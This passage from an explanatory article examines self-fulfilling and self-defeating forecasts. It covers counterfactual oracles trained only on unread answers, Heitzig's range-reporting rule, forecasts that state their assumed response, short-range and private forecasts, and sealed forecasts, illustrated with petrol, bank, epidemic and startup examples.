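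The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen in that case. An unread answer can't affect the outcome, so a proper scoring rule again rewards honesty. In the petrol example, it would answer 20%, the chance of a shortage without a forecast. In the bank example, if depositors would have stayed calm without a forecast, it would answer 5%, which would not start a run.

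Its answers will often be wrong once people read them. For example, the chance of a petrol shortage could be 30% after people read a forecast of 20%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read the prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 10 without a prediction therefore made 13 after the network predicted 10. The self-consistent prediction, which would have been correct even after people read it, was 17.5, but the network's training did not reward finding it. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden but not when people read them.

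This mismatch is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want answers that will be self-defeating. An epidemic forecaster trained this way could predict how bad an outbreak would get without a warning, and would not be penalized if the warning worked.

Training takes many questions because the oracle learns only from those whose answers are hidden. If the system hides 1% of answers, people must ask 100,000 questions for the oracle to learn from 1,000, and they must do without those 1,000 answers. They can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Questions about an action also require someone to take that action while the answer is hidden. For example, an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only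 if someone tries the treatment without seeing the oracle's answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* has the system plan in a model of the world where nobody reads its answers, so the real answers don't have to be hidden. But the system's forecasts are then only as good as that model.

As people come to rely on forecasts, withholding one may also start to affect the outcome. If an oracle published a forecast for every bank each Monday, depositors might become alarmed when their bank's forecast was missing. The outcome would then show what happens when an expected forecast is missing, rather than what would happen if nobody made forecasts.

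### Reporting a range

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, which is not the world its readers are in. Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since that is why people ask for them, but worries that an oracle could choose between several self-consistent answers. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range determined by a rule fixed in advance. The rule selects the smallest range that includes the probability of the event if the oracle gives no answer, and that still contains the resulting probability whichever number or narrower range inside it people act on.

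In the petrol example, the range must include 20%, the chance without an answer. If people acted on 20%, the chance would be 30%, so the range must include that too. Acting on 30% would give 35%, acting on 35% would give 37.5%, and so on towards 40%. The oracle therefore reports "20% to 40%". In general, the range runs from the no-answer chance to the self-consistent forecast reached by repeatedly correcting it. This holds if the reaction function is continuous and never falls, and if people react to a range no more strongly than they would to some number within it.

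Giving a range makes the forecast less precise. A forecaster who could correctly publish 40% instead gives a range 20 points wide. Readers may also mistake the width for ordinary uncertainty about petrol supplies, when it comes entirely from drivers' reactions.

The ranges are wider still when forecasts tend to defeat themselves. In the earlier epidemic example, the chance was 0.9 − 0.5*p* and the self-consistent forecast was 60%. If the chance is 90% without a warning, the range must include both 90% and 45%, which is the chance if people act on a forecast of 90%, so the oracle would report "45% to 90%".

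Heitzig also considers a founder who asks whether her startup will succeed. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all be self-consistent, and the chance without an answer is 40%. Repeated correction from 40% leads to 10%, so under the same conditions the range is 10% to 40%, which excludes 80% and 90%. Another version of the rule includes every self-consistent forecast, but its range of 10% to 90% gives the founder very little information. When Heitzig assumed that vague answers unsettle the founder, the general rule, which doesn't require an unbroken range, gave 10% to about 26% plus some isolated numbers up to 40%.

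The oracle no longer chooses, but someone has to choose the rule before it answers. The oracle must also know how people would react to ranges nobody has published, and Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this.

### Stating the assumed response

A simpler method, which needs no new scoring system, is to replace a single warning with two forecasts, one that assumes no response and one that assumes people act. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends this. It suggests that climate scientists sometimes sound gloomier in the media than in their papers because they fear that a forecast allowing for new policies would weaken support for those policies. Two forecasts would let them give both the warning and the likely outcome. The essay also suggests that experts disagree so much about the risks of AI partly because some assume strict regulation and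 others don't.

Publishing the assumption behind each forecast doesn't remove the forecast's influence, but it lets readers see what the number depends on. This works best when the assumption is exact enough to check, such as "if 60% of adults are vaccinated by March" rather than "if society responds." If people do respond, nobody will be able to check the forecast that assumed they wouldn't.

The method also leaves out how likely the response is, and forecasting that can itself affect what people do. Suppose an epidemic has an 80% chance of overwhelming hospitals without precautions and a 10% chance with them. If the agency adds that people are 90% likely to take precautions, the overall forecast becomes 17%. Some people may hear only the 17% and skip the precautions.

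### Short-range and private forecasts

Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by forecasting only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid-19 project that forecast only periods too short for new public-health measures to affect the figures much. A forecast of next week's hospital admissions mostly concerns people who already have the virus. But even a short-term forecast can change the outcome when people react quickly, as depositors can empty a bank within days. Short-term forecasts also give too little warning to a hospital that wants to build a new ward.

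Keeping a forecast private prevents the public from reacting to it, but the people who receive it can still act on it. A lender who learns that a borrower is likely to default can raise the interest rate and cause the default. A hedge fund can move a share price by trading. Secrecy also makes this influence harder to see, because outsiders can't connect the outcome with a forecast they never saw. It gives an advantage to whoever paid for the forecast, and a private epidemic warning is of little use to most of the people at risk.

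A forecaster can remove her forecast's influence on the outcome by sealing it until after the event. That helps nobody prepare, but it gives a clean test of her accuracy. If she seals a random half of her forecasts and publishes the rest, she can also measure her influence by comparing the outcomes of the two groups. With self-consistent petrol forecasts, about 40% of towns with a published forecast would have shortages, compared with 20% of towns with a sealed one. With 100 towns in each group, she could measure that 20-point difference to within about 12 points.
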